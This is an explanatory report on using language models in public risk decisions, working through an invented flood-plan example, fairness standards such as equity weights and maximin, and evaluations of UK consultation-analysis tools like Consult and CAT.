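# Safeguards for using language models in public risk decisions: diversity, equity and the protection of vulnerable people

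## Public risk decisions and the uses of language models in them

Public risk governance is how public bodies frame, assess, decide on, manage and communicate risks that many people share, such as floods, unsafe water, disease and road danger. Public bodies have begun to use language models ("models" for short) for parts of this work. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. A model can label thousands of public comments in an afternoon, shorten a long report or draft a plan, but it can also leave out a complaint that only a few people made. Such mistakes matter most for vulnerable stakeholders, people or groups who suffer harm from a decision more easily than others or have less influence over it.

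### Decisions that bind people who disagree with them

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit body that ran from 2003 to 2023, produced an influential account of the field. Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart led the work on its framework, as Morgan, Florin and colleagues recount in *The International Risk Governance Council* (2025). IRGC (2017) defined risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an event or activity for something that humans value. Renn (2008), in *White Paper on Risk Governance*, distinguished risk from hazard, which is only the potential for harm. A river that floods is a hazard even if nobody lives beside it, but it poses a risk only when the water can reach people, houses or crops.

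A risk decision is public when it is binding. In *Risk governance*, van Asselt and Renn use "governance" for the many actors and processes that lead to "collective binding decisions". A household that buys sandbags decides for itself, whereas an authority that builds a flood wall on one bank of a river decides for everybody on both. Public bodies also make grave decisions about single families. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on case notes at a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help to track a family's progress, but they missed the cases that called for a social worker's trained judgement. When a risk is shared, making one group safer can also leave another worse off, a difficulty that is mostly absent from casework.

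In an invented example, a river authority must choose a flood plan for 1,000 households. Of these, 940 live in houses and flats on somewhat higher ground, which still floods in a bad year. The other 60 live in a mobile-home park on low ground by the river, where they own their homes but rent the plots from the park's owner. The authority can afford only one of two plans. Plan A is a high floodwall along the town bank, which leaves the park outside. Plan B combines a lower wall with raised plots and a second road out of the park, which gives the town less protection but gives the park some. Residents can send written comments and attend meetings before the authority's board votes.

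### The stages of risk governance

IRGC's short description of the framework lists five tasks: "frame, assess, evaluate, manage and communicate". These do not follow a strict order. Communication takes place during all the other stages, and Renn warned that the steps he grouped under "pre-assessment" do not always come before assessment.

Framing determines what the problem is. Renn described it as selecting and interpreting phenomena as relevant risk topics, and he expected conflict over it because official agencies, the producers of a risk, the people exposed to it and the media all take part. The river authority's engineers may see the problem as damage to buildings, while a park tenant may worry about getting two children out at night along the only road. If the board chooses damage to buildings, it will have decided, before anyone measures any water, that sixty inexpensive homes will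 hardly affect the total.

Some of the framing is in technical conventions, where it is easy to miss. Renn's examples include the rule for combining different harms on one scale and the way to treat unequal effects on different groups. He thought such conventions were unavoidable and did not discredit the results, but he insisted that interested parties should know about them and understand the reasons for them.

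Assessment, which IRGC called appraisal, consists of a risk assessment and a concern assessment. The risk assessment estimates the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability. Exposure is contact between the water and whatever it can damage, and vulnerability is how severe the resulting harm is. The park is both exposed and vulnerable, because it lies low and a mobile home can lift off its supports in water that a brick house would survive. The concern assessment, which includes public comments, then collects what people think, value and fear about the risk, including any dispute over who gains and who loses. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, IRGC listed inappropriate use of artificial intelligence among the things that can go wrong in assessment, and it repeated the warning for the stage when agencies carry out a decision.

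Evaluation means judging whether a risk is acceptable as it stands, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable. IRGC tied the number of people who take part to the state of knowledge. For a simple risk, regulators and industry experts are enough. Outside scientists join them if the risk is complex, the affected people if it is uncertain, and civil society at large if it is ambiguous, meaning that values and interests clash. An authority that classes its river as merely complex, because hydrologists can model it, therefore has an excuse for leaving the park out, even though IRGC also wrote that people whom a risk could affect should be involved. The choice between Plan A and Plan B is surely ambiguous in IRGC's sense, because it requires deciding how much of the town's safety to give up for the park's, which cannot be settled with a hydrological model.

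Management means generating options, choosing one, carrying it out, monitoring the result and revising the choice if conditions change. Dutch flood management, one of IRGC's examples, plans for that revision from the start. IRGC also wanted responsibility for appraisal to be clearly separate from responsibility for management, to keep both objective and accountable, though Renn conceded that the separation is less clear in practice. Using a language model can make it less clear still. If one system summarises the comments and then drafts the recommendation, an error in the summary reaches the board as both evidence and advice.

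IRGC describes communication as a two-way process that starts early. Its cautionary case is the Italian town of L'Aquila, where officials met scientists in 2009 to discuss a series of small tremors. The scientists told them that the evidence was uncertain, but the authorities told residents to stay calm and said that no major earthquake was impending. One struck six days after the meeting. The uncertainty was lost between the experts and the public, which can happen whenever someone condenses expert advice, whether or not they use a language model.

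### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens people actually wrote more probable. If a prompt ends with "After the flood, the family rang its" and most flood stories in the training text concern homeowners, the model might give "insurer" a probability of 0.30 and "landlord" 0.02 (both figures are invented). It would then choose "insurer" fifteen times as often. Developers later tune the model on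 example answers, people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions. Tuning changes what the model emphasises, how it phrases things and what it declines to do, so the people who write the examples and rate the answers also influence its output.

A model's output on a local question therefore relies on what people elsewhere have written about similar questions, unless someone supplies the local facts. The Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman warn in *LLMs In The Public Sector* (ETHOS, 2025) of gaps in a model's suggestions when its training data come largely from non-local contexts. In public health, *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to documented disparities between languages and between regions. In the river authority's case, the output would cover floodwalls fluently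 but include very little about who rents a pitch in the park.

### Five uses

Officials can set up a model for the same task in different ways. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports a test in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents through four modes of use. They found no technical criterion for choosing a mode and treat the choice as a governance decision that trades off speed, cost, depth and oversight. Five uses of language models bear on public risk decisions, and the evidence that they are in working use is much stronger for some than for others.

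- Sorting comments. Consult, a British government tool, put more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The US health department has run a pilot on public comments too, as *When Models Disagree* (2026) notes.
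- Writing summaries. Redbox, another British tool, helped 5,330 officials at its peak to condense long documents and draft briefing notes, though the UK government has since stopped developing it. That was office paperwork, and condensing the views of a divided public is a different job.
- Standing in for absent people. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which generative agents, models that act out people, simulate human behaviour to inform public health policy. A model told to answer as if it were a member of some group is a simulated stakeholder.
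- Running discussion. With Dembrane, a European product, people record their small-group conversations on their phones, and the software can return themes while they are still in the room for them to challenge and refine, as Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026) describes. This comes close to running a discussion, but people still do the chairing.
- Giving advice. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set up a pilot in two of its regions to help local governments draft hazard mitigation plans with generative AI. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* gives aims rather than results, and its parent department, in DHS (2025), lists the pilot among those it tested. Researchers have gone a step nearer to recommendation: Lei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster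 Management*, describe a system that retrieves records of past floods, assesses the risk and recommends actions.

In the FEMA case, a local government without an approved plan cannot get money from certain federal programmes, which allocated over $3 billion in the 2023 fiscal year. A small town with no planner on its staff therefore has a strong reason to accept a competent draft.

The river authority could use a model in all five ways within a few weeks. It might have the model sort the comments, summarise them for the board, simulate a park tenant to predict what real tenants would say, run an online meeting and finally recommend a plan.

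### Who is heard, who bears the risk, who can stop a harm

Promises that a language model will be fair tend to conflate three questions. Diversity concerns who is heard, meaning the range of people, views and experience that reaches a decision. Equity concerns who bears the risk and who gains, and whether that division is fair given differences in people's starting positions. Protection concerns who can stop or undo a harm. IRGC's list of common failures has separate entries for excluding stakeholders or their views and for allotting risks and benefits unfairly. Two failures of protection also appear in the list: decision-makers being isolated from the impact of their decisions, and failure to revisit a decision in the light of new knowledge.

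FEMA's description of its pilot shows how easily hearing people can be confused with treating them fairly. FEMA wrote that human checks would keep the outputs accurate, and that transparency and stakeholder feedback would promote "reliable, fair, and unbiased AI tools". Feedback lets people be heard, but it doesn't let them halt a plan, and whether it changes who gets flooded depends on what the authority does with it. IRGC was more careful, writing only that involving stakeholders *can* make decisions fairer.

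In the valley, a decision can achieve one of the three without achieving another. Suppose all 60 park households write in, a model sorts every comment correctly, and the board reads them all and votes for Plan A. The board has heard the tenants, but their homes will still flood. Now suppose the board instead picks Plan B without consulting anybody. The park does better by most standards of fairness, including those that use equity weights, which make harm to worse-off people count for more. But one of the tenants could have told the engineers that a wheelchair user can't leave a home on a raised pitch without a ramp.

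Protection can fail even when diversity and equity have gone well. The board might hear everyone, vote for Plan B, and a year later spend the money meant for the park's second road on a cost overrun at the wall. The harm might also start with the model, if it writes in a summary that most park tenants would rather move away when only three of them wrote that. A tenant who spots the error can complain, but the complaint changes nothing unless it reaches somebody with a corrective role, meaning a task that includes the power to find and correct a model's errors. Here, that person would need the power to send the summary back before the board votes or to reopen the decision afterwards.

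## Identifying who is vulnerable and choosing a standard of fairness

Someone responsible for correcting a model's output can recognise an unfair summary or recommendation only if the authority has already worked out who stands to lose and what it means by "fair". Officials need a flood map, estimates of gains and losses, some visits and a debate about values to do this, but they don't need a language model. They should finish this work before a model processes any comments.

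Suppose the two plans cost the same, and the river authority's engineers have estimated how each would affect households compared with doing nothing. Plan A is worth 500 a year to each of the 940 town households but costs each of the 60 park households 1,000 a year, because the high wall pushes water towards them. Plan B is worth 380 a year to each town household and 700 a year to each park household.

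### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes his method for finding the parties to a risk. The analyst first lists the people concerned and gives each one or more of three roles: exposed to the risk, beneficiary of it, or decision-maker. The analyst then divides the roles more finely and looks for ethically troubling combinations. The last step is deliberation, which includes weighing risk against benefit for each individual instead of only for the whole population.

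Every household in the valley is exposed, and the town households also benefit under Plan A. The park households are exposed, get nothing from the wall and have no vote on the board, and that combination should worry the authority most. It is easier to overlook the park's owner, who collects rent because people live on low ground but does not live there.

Hansson and his colleague Hélène Hermansson also wrote seven questions about how the three roles relate. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) apply them to small nuclear reactors in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*. The same questions, put to Plan A, give these answers:

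1. *How far do the exposed people benefit from the risk?* The tenants don't benefit at all. They lose 1,000 a year so that others can be drier.
2. *Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?* Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand take this question as a guard against loading more risk on people who already carry some. The park was the lowest ground before anyone proposed a wall.
3. *Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?* The authority could pay the tenants. Some people regard such payments as bribes, so it might offer something in kind, such as the second road.
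4. *How far do the exposed people decide?* They can write in and attend meetings, but they can't vote.
5. *Do they have all the relevant information?* Information is relevant if it would change what a person does. A tenant about to replace a boiler would want to know that Plan A raises the water around it.
6. *Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?* There are small children and future tenants.
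7. *Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?* If most board members live in the town, they do.

An official could answer most of these questions in a week. They are useful for finding weak parties, but the second is whether a distribution is fair, and it comes with no test for deciding that. Hermansson and Hansson accept that the answer depends on one's moral theory.

If the authority uses a language model, it needs to repeat the analysis for the model itself. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) uses the same three roles for the people around an AI system. The official who saves a week of reading benefits from the model, and so does the company that sells it. The tenant whose comment it mislabels is exposed to the error and probably never agreed to the use of the model.

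### What the authority owes to people who depend on it

*Why bioethics needs a concept* notes that bioethicists often define vulnerability as a raised risk of harm, a reduced capacity to protect oneself, or both. These definitions treat vulnerability as a fact about the vulnerable person. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin instead treated it as a relation, in which people are vulnerable to somebody whose choices can harm or protect them.

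Goodin started from the duties most people think they owe to their children, friends and clients but not to strangers to the same degree. A child's dependence on what the parents do explains their duty better than a promise or contract does. Goodin thought the latter explanation implausible for parents because, as the blog post *Parental Responsibility* recounts, people generally don't choose their children the way they choose friends or business partners. If dependence creates the duty, it extends beyond the family, because strangers may depend on our choices too. Another post, *The Vulnerability Principle*, gives the general rule that we have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to our choices or dependent on them. Goodin concluded that state welfare services are morally on a par with the care we give family and friends.

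The tenants depend on the river authority to build a road or move a wall because they can't do either themselves. On Goodin's view, the authority therefore has a special responsibility for them, whether or not it ever promised them anything. Park households also depend on the authority's decision much more than town households do. Switching from Plan A to Plan B changes a park household's position by an estimated 1,700 a year, about fourteen times the 120 for a town household.

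Critics have found gaps in Goodin's theory. *Health Without Care?*, which is about doctors and nurses who leave poor countries, points out that dependence alone does not explain why a particular party should carry a larger than average share of the duty. The tenants also depend on the park's owner and on the fire service, and Goodin's rule gives no way to divide the duty among them. *Vulnerability as a normative concept* objects that "vulnerability" in Goodin's theory seems merely to describe a susceptibility. If so, the moral force comes from an underlying principle that we should bring about certain consequences.

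According to the same paper, Goodin asked decision-makers to notice where they can affect some people's interests much more than others'. He did not ask them to give extra weight to vulnerable people's interests. So an authority can accept everything he wrote and still not know how much gain in the town justifies a given loss in the park.

### Layers instead of labels

Once officials have found the mobile-home park, simply labeling its residents a vulnerable group risks stereotyping them. *Shared decision making in mental health* reports that this label was supposed to bring safeguards to people with mental illness, but it also brought stigma and overprotection. Researchers also left them out of studies, so doctors learned less about them. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* points out that older people are ill more often on average, but nobody can infer from this how vulnerable a particular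 woman of eighty is.

The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna agreed with much of this but kept the concept of vulnerability. She proposed thinking of it as layers that depend on circumstances and can differ between members of the same group. In her example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells, a woman becomes vulnerable by living in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, not simply by being a woman, and she is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes a layer as a disposition, meaning a raised chance of harm in a particular setting, and a trigger as the condition that turns it into actual harm. Some layers cascade, meaning that harm in one sets off harm in others.

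One park tenant might have four layers: a home on low ground, no car, a night job and no savings. A warning issued at 2 a.m. is the trigger. She misses it because she is at work, and her home floods. Without savings she can't rent elsewhere, so she moves in with relatives an hour away and loses her job. Her neighbour has the same address, but also a van and a brother in town. The label would not distinguish between them, and it would leave out a man in the town who uses a wheelchair and lives in a basement flat.

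Layers are also easier to act on. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* stresses, in discussing Luna's approach, that people acquire and lose them one by one. The authority can therefore remove one layer without waiting to remove the rest. The second road deals with being cut off, but a telephone warning system would help the night worker more.

Some field evidence suggests that the approach finds difficulties a list of vulnerable groups would miss. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* reports on research in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, where researchers first asked key informants whom to recruit as vulnerable. The informants named groups, such as people with other illnesses, health workers and wage workers. Community members' own accounts then showed a wider range of difficulties, which combined differently in each person. The study was qualitative and covered one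 emergency, so it can't show how often a list fails, but it suggests that officials should use group labels to decide which households to visit, then ask each household what would go wrong for them in an emergency.

Luna's layers could easily become another list of boxes to tick, which *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* warns against for taxonomies of vulnerability. Visits also take staff time and collect private details that some tenants won't want on file. The burden is small for sixty households, but an authority with sixty thousand would have to visit a sample.

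### Greatest net benefit

Once officials know who could lose, they need a rule for ranking the plans. The simplest is to add up everybody's gains, subtract everybody's losses and take the plan with the larger total.

Plan A: 940 × 500 − 60 × 1,000 = 470,000 − 60,000 = 410,000

Plan B: 940 × 380 + 60 × 700 = 357,200 + 42,000 = 399,200

Plan A is better by 10,800 a year. If the yearly figures stay constant, discounting, which gives less weight to later years, would not change the ranking because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion.

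This standard counts a unit of money the same whoever receives it. That keeps officials from favouring their friends, but in this case it matters who receives the money. Plan A's lead is also small, since Plan B would rank higher if the wall were worth 488 a year to each town household instead of 500, an error of about 2%. Economists call the figure at which a ranking reverses a switching value, and the authority should report it next to the total.

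### Equity weights

An equity weight multiplies a group's gains and losses before they are added to those of other groups. If *w* is the weight on the park and the town's weight is 1, Plan A is worth 470,000 − 60,000*w* and Plan B is worth 357,200 + 42,000*w*. The plans are worth the same when 102,000*w* = 112,800, so *w* is about 1.11. The board will prefer Plan B if it thinks a unit of money matters at least 11% more to a park household than to a town household.

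The usual argument for such a weight is that an extra 1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. A technical review for the UK Department for Transport shows how this becomes a formula. It takes the extra wellbeing from one more unit of income, called the marginal utility of income, to be income raised to the power −η (the Greek letter eta; the review writes it as mu). Dividing a group's marginal utility by that of a household on average income gives the weight:

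weight = (average income / group income)^η

Eta sets how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. When eta is 0, all weights are 1 and the rule is again to choose the option with the greatest net benefit. When eta is 1, a group with half the average income gets a weight of 2.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for appraising spending, sets eta at 1.3, citing a review of international evidence. It uses the national median income as "average income" and the group's median as "group income". It adjusts both for household size and make-up, since a family of four needs more income than a single person to live equally well. Analysts who use weights must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one.

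Suppose the adjusted median income is 36,000 both nationally and in the town, and 24,000 in the park. The weight on the park is then 1.5 to the power 1.3, or about 1.69.

| Weight on the park | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 410,000 | 399,200 | A by 10,800 |
| 1.50 (eta = 1.0) | 380,000 | 420,200 | B by 40,200 |
| 1.69 (eta = 1.3) | 368,600 | 428,180 | B by 59,580 |
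| 1.84 (eta = 1.5) | 359,600 | 434,480 | B by 74,880 |

The table includes other values because eta is not settled, even inside the Treasury. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting gives examples of plausible values from 1.0 to 1.5 and assumes 1.0 for discounting, whereas the Treasury uses 1.3 for equity weights. The choice does not change the ranking in the valley. With eta at 1.3, Plan B wins if park incomes are at least about 7% below town incomes, and with eta at 1.0, if they are at least about 10% below. If the town gets its own weight, the national average cancels out of this comparison because both weights contain it, so a dispute about the right average would affect the totals but not the ranking.

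A weight based only on income misses other differences in vulnerability, though. The night worker and her neighbour with the van get the same weight if they earn the same. Nor does the weight show whether the tenants keep the benefit, since the park's owner might raise the plot rents once the park is safer. Economists call who finally gains "incidence", and the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* includes research on it for transport. If the owner took the whole 700 and had a weight of 1, the tenants' weight would have to exceed 1.18 instead of 1.11 for Plan B to win. That is still well below 1.69, but the tenants would only have avoided a loss, and a board that meant to help them should know that.

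Governments rarely calculate net benefits for particular groups or use equity weights. In *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (2026), Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu examined 907 benefit–cost analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, dated 2016 to 2020. Only three calculated net benefits for a particular part of the population, and only five, all British, used equity weights. The sample mostly left out public spending programmes, so the findings apply more to regulations than to projects such as floodwalls. Even so, an authority that adopted equity weights would have few worked examples to follow.

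### Whether redistribution belongs in taxes and transfers

Many economists dislike equity weights because they think projects should produce the largest total benefit, and taxes and cash transfers should then share it out. A rule that favours poorer people in every project discourages earning, much as a tax does, and also leads to worse projects.

The flood figures support this objection. Suppose the board builds Plan A and the town pays each park household 1,700 a year. Each park household then gains 700, the same as under Plan B. The payments cost each town household about 109, which leaves it a gain of 391, compared with 380 under Plan B. Nobody is worse off than under Plan B, and 940 households are slightly better off.

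Somebody must actually make the payment. A board that votes for Plan A because the town *could* compensate the park, and then sends no money, has chosen Plan A without compensation. National taxes won't compensate the park either, since they depend on income and not on which side of a wall a person lives. Transfers also have costs. HM Treasury notes that taxes distort the economy, though it tells analysts to leave the cost of raising funds out of most appraisals. In the valley, if distortion and administration used up more than about a tenth of what the town paid, the town could no longer make the tenants as well off as under Plan B without becoming worse off than under Plan B itself. Compensation also does not protect people from physical danger, such as a wheelchair user who cannot get out of a flooded home.

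So the objection is strong when the transfer actually happens, costs little and can make up for the harm. British practice does not fit the objection well. Cecot and colleagues found that officials used weights mainly for policies that moved income between richer and poorer people, where redistribution belongs according to the objection, and hardly ever for other regulations. If the river authority wants to rely on compensation, it should write the 1,700 into Plan A as a binding commitment and have the board vote on that package.

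### Priority to the worst off

Equity weights like the Treasury's count everyone's wellbeing equally and adjust only because the same amount of money adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's. Prioritarianism holds that a gain in wellbeing also matters more morally when it goes to someone who is worse off. A prioritarian would therefore give the park a weight above 1.69, and could consider disability or isolation as well as income when judging who is worse off.

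How much extra weight to give, and whether people's own choices should reduce it, are matters of judgement. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2018), in *Toward a Responsibility‑Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*, defend a version of prioritarianism that takes responsibility into account, and argue that it can accommodate many of the plausible ethical requirements of managing risks to society. In the valley, the board would have to find out whether the park was the only place the tenants could afford. If it was, the argument that they chose to live by a river, which somebody will certainly make, is a weak reason to give them less weight.

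Maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is stricter. It ranks options by the position of whoever ends up worst off and ignores everyone else. On the invented incomes, a typical park household would be at 23,000 under Plan A and 24,700 under Plan B, so Plan B wins. It would still win if the high wall were worth 5,000 a year to each town household instead of 500. Under equity weights, Plan A would then win, because Plan B would need a weight of about 43. Most people would probably switch to Plan A too, which illustrates the standard complaint that maximin lets a small loss to a few people outweigh any gain to everyone else.

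### A limit that no one may be made to exceed

The standards so far all use average yearly amounts, which can hide what people fear. An average loss of 1,000 a year could mean spending 1,000 every year on ruined carpets, or a 1% yearly chance of losing a home worth 100,000. It leaves out the chance of drowning unless somebody has put a price on that.

A limit on individual risk addresses this directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand reproduce, require that nuclear facilities yield an overall benefit and that no individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm, however large the overall benefit. In practice, the agency applies this limit by setting maximum radiation doses.

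Philosophers have had trouble saying where such a limit comes from. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that a right not to be exposed to any risk of harm would have entirely implausible consequences, even though it might seem to follow from a right not to be harmed, since almost everything we do in a modern society puts somebody at some risk. Robert Nozick, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, raised a version of this puzzle when he asked how small a probability of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate the person's rights.

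Hansson proposes a standard that doesn't require a number. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of a disputed kind of research, he holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger each other, but nearly all of them benefit from being allowed to drive. Plan A on its own fails this test because the tenants' extra exposure benefits the town rather than them. The authority could answer that the tenants benefit from its other projects, but it would then have to name those projects.

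A board still needs a numerical limit. Suppose it decides that no resident may face a yearly chance of death by flooding above 1 in 10,000, and the engineers estimate the chance for the park's residents at 1 in 2,000 under Plan A and 1 in 20,000 under Plan B. The board must then reject Plan A, however much it would benefit the town. If both plans were under the limit, the board would need another standard to choose between them. If both were over it, the authority would have to find a third plan or help people move.

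### Recording the choice before using a model

On these figures, Plan A has the greatest net benefit, but Plan B is better by the other standards. No calculation can determine which standard is right. HM Treasury leaves decision-makers to balance the considerations in value for money, and in the valley the decision-maker is the board, not its consultants or software supplier.

The board should make the choice before it asks a language model for anything. Suppose an official gives a model the estimates and asks it to recommend the plan that best "balances the interests" of residents. That neutral-sounding phrase has several meanings. If the model adds up all the gains, it will recommend Plan A. It will also recommend Plan A if it counts the households that do better under each plan, since 940 do better under A. If it treats town and park as two parties with equal claims and averages their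 gains, Plan A scores −250 and Plan B scores 540. That method gives each park household the weight of almost sixteen town households, which perhaps nobody on the board intended.

Even a careful model's recommendation implies a weight for the park if it is based only on these figures. That weight is below 1.11 if the model recommends Plan A and above 1.11 if it recommends Plan B. The priorities that models apply in practice should be tested, but the board should not take its own standard from the results.

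The record can be short. It might read: "We reject any plan that leaves a resident with a yearly chance of death by flooding above 1 in 10,000. We rank the remaining plans by net benefit with equity weights, eta 1.3, and publish the unweighted totals too." It should also give the incomes used, the reasons for the standard, the date, the names of those who approved it, the answers to Hansson's questions and the layers that officials found on their visits. A tenant who doubts a later recommendation can use the record to redo the calculation.

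## Sorting public comments by theme

Once the river authority has recorded its standard of fairness, it can ask residents what they think of the two plans. Suppose it receives 500 comments, 470 from the town and 30 from the park. In ten of the park's comments, residents point out that the only road out floods before the homes do, which nobody in the town mentions.

An official could read 500 comments in a few days, but British government departments run about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Two teams have therefore built tools that use language models to do most of the sorting. The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the government, built Consult, which sorted the responses to the water review. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Both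 tools first produce a list of themes and then label each comment with the themes it mentions, a step called theme mapping.

### From comments to a list of themes

DSIT's *Consult*, the transparency record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, describes a chain of prompts to a language model:

1. The model expands the consultation question with background about the proposal.
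2. It labels each comment as agreeing or disagreeing.
3. It takes the comments in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges similar themes from different batches into a much shorter list.
5. It rewrites the themes in neutral words.
6. It goes through the comments again and assigns to each one any themes from the list that it mentions, with a reason.

The ten comments about the road are most at risk in step 4. The model might list "escape from the park" in one batch and then merge it into "roads and traffic", next to complaints about construction lorries. Step 6 can't undo the merge, because the model chooses only from the list. A neutral theme name can also hide disagreement. "Second road" would cover both a tenant who needs the road and a town resident who thinks it's a waste of money, so the board needs to see the agreement labels beside the count.

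Officials approve the list of themes before the mapping starts. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, watched Scottish Government staff do this for a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The staff read the short list, the longer list from before the final merging, and some example responses. They could ask an engineer to merge, split, add or reword themes. They found the work slow and mentally tiring.

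The approved list still had gaps. When reviewers later checked the mapping, they added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. Some of these labels were mistakes or a way to mark a negative comment, but some marked themes missing from the list. Reviewers said afterwards that most of the "Other" themes had been on the long list, so the model had found them but they were lost in the merging. The tool used "Other" only 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", because the tool had recorded people who gave an unlisted reason as having given none.

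The CAT differs in ways that might help the ten tenants. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the model goes through the comments several times in shuffled order before it merges the themes, and it searches separately for rare themes. Officials then read the list of themes and a random sample of the comments, so they may notice themes the list lacks. To map comments to themes, the tool runs the model several times and keeps the themes that a majority of runs assign.

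### One F1 score by hand

A park tenant writes, "Mum's in a wheelchair, the road goes under first, and he'll put our rent up if you raise the pitches." An official assigns the comment three themes from the approved list: disabled access, escape routes and plot rents. The tool assigns escape routes and damage to homes. It gets one theme right, adds one wrongly and misses two.

Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the official also chose, here 1 out of 2. Recall is the share of the official's themes that the tool found, here 1 out of 3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

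F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.333 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.40

A tool can't get a high score by assigning every theme, which lowers precision, or by assigning only the safest one, which lowers recall. Evaluators calculate a score for each comment and average them, so a long comment counts no more than a short one.

Plain percentage agreement makes the same result look much better. If the list has 20 themes, the tool and the official agree on 17 of the 20 yes-or-no decisions (85%), mostly because neither chose themes such as "wildlife" or "parking". That is why the Department for Transport can report 93% agreement and an F1 score of 0.75 for the same test.

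Missing the mention of the wheelchair lowers the F1 score exactly as much as missing a remark about the view. The score is also calculated as if the official's labels were correct, though two careful people often label the same comment differently.

### The disability benefits consultation

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions consulted on changes to health and disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked Consult's labels on 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Two reviewers separately checked each answer in the double review phase, and one did in the single review phase. After the consultation closed, reviewers also checked a small sample to make sure late responses had not made the themes out of date.

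| Phase | Answers | Comparison | Identical themes | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double review | 17,000 | Reviewer with reviewer | 65% | 0.710 |
| Single review | 70,738 | Consult with reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Check after closing | 3,400 | Consult with reviewer | 73% | 0.849 |

The Incubator concluded that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process. Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, they could read 75 words in that time, and answers that took 10 to 20 seconds averaged only 33 words. This left little time to check the list of themes for anything missing. Still, reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so they found many more missing themes than wrong ones.

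### The water review and the planned rollout

The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that 96% of the responses to its water review came through four organised campaigns. It used the Consult tool on written answers to its questionnaire and included campaign answers to matching questions. Water companies, regulators and charities often sent long submissions that did not fit the questionnaire, and policy experts read those one by one.

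This split had a practical reason, but it gave closer attention to organisations with staff to write long documents. In the valley, the park owner's solicitor might send forty pages, which an expert would read, while the tenant's one sentence would go through the tool.

The mapping cost £240. The UK government reported that the Consult tool had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. In a smaller exercise with 800 responses, officials using the tool identified the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write their report, according to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*.

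The Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments during its pilot and will be available to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand already exceeds capacity. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* states that the team can't take on new consultations for now, and the registration page, *Consult* (2026), offers a waiting list.

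### Reviewers who start from the tool's answer

In the disability benefits study, reviewers saw each comment with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks they disagreed with. Reviewers who see a model's labels first may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Blind review, in which people label the comments without first seeing the model's labels, is therefore a harder test of the model.

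The design also affects the comparison between reviewers, because two people who edit the same draft differently will usually end up closer to the draft than to each other. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B, then one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Each reviewer's labels score 0.80 against Consult's, but only 0.67 against the other reviewer's. So the tool could well score 0.816 against a reviewer, and reviewers 0.710 against each other, even if the draft had errors that no reviewer corrected.

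The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between those phases. If this made the list clearer and the work easier, agreement between two reviewers in the second phase might also have been higher than 0.710. That agreement couldn't be measured because only one person checked each answer.

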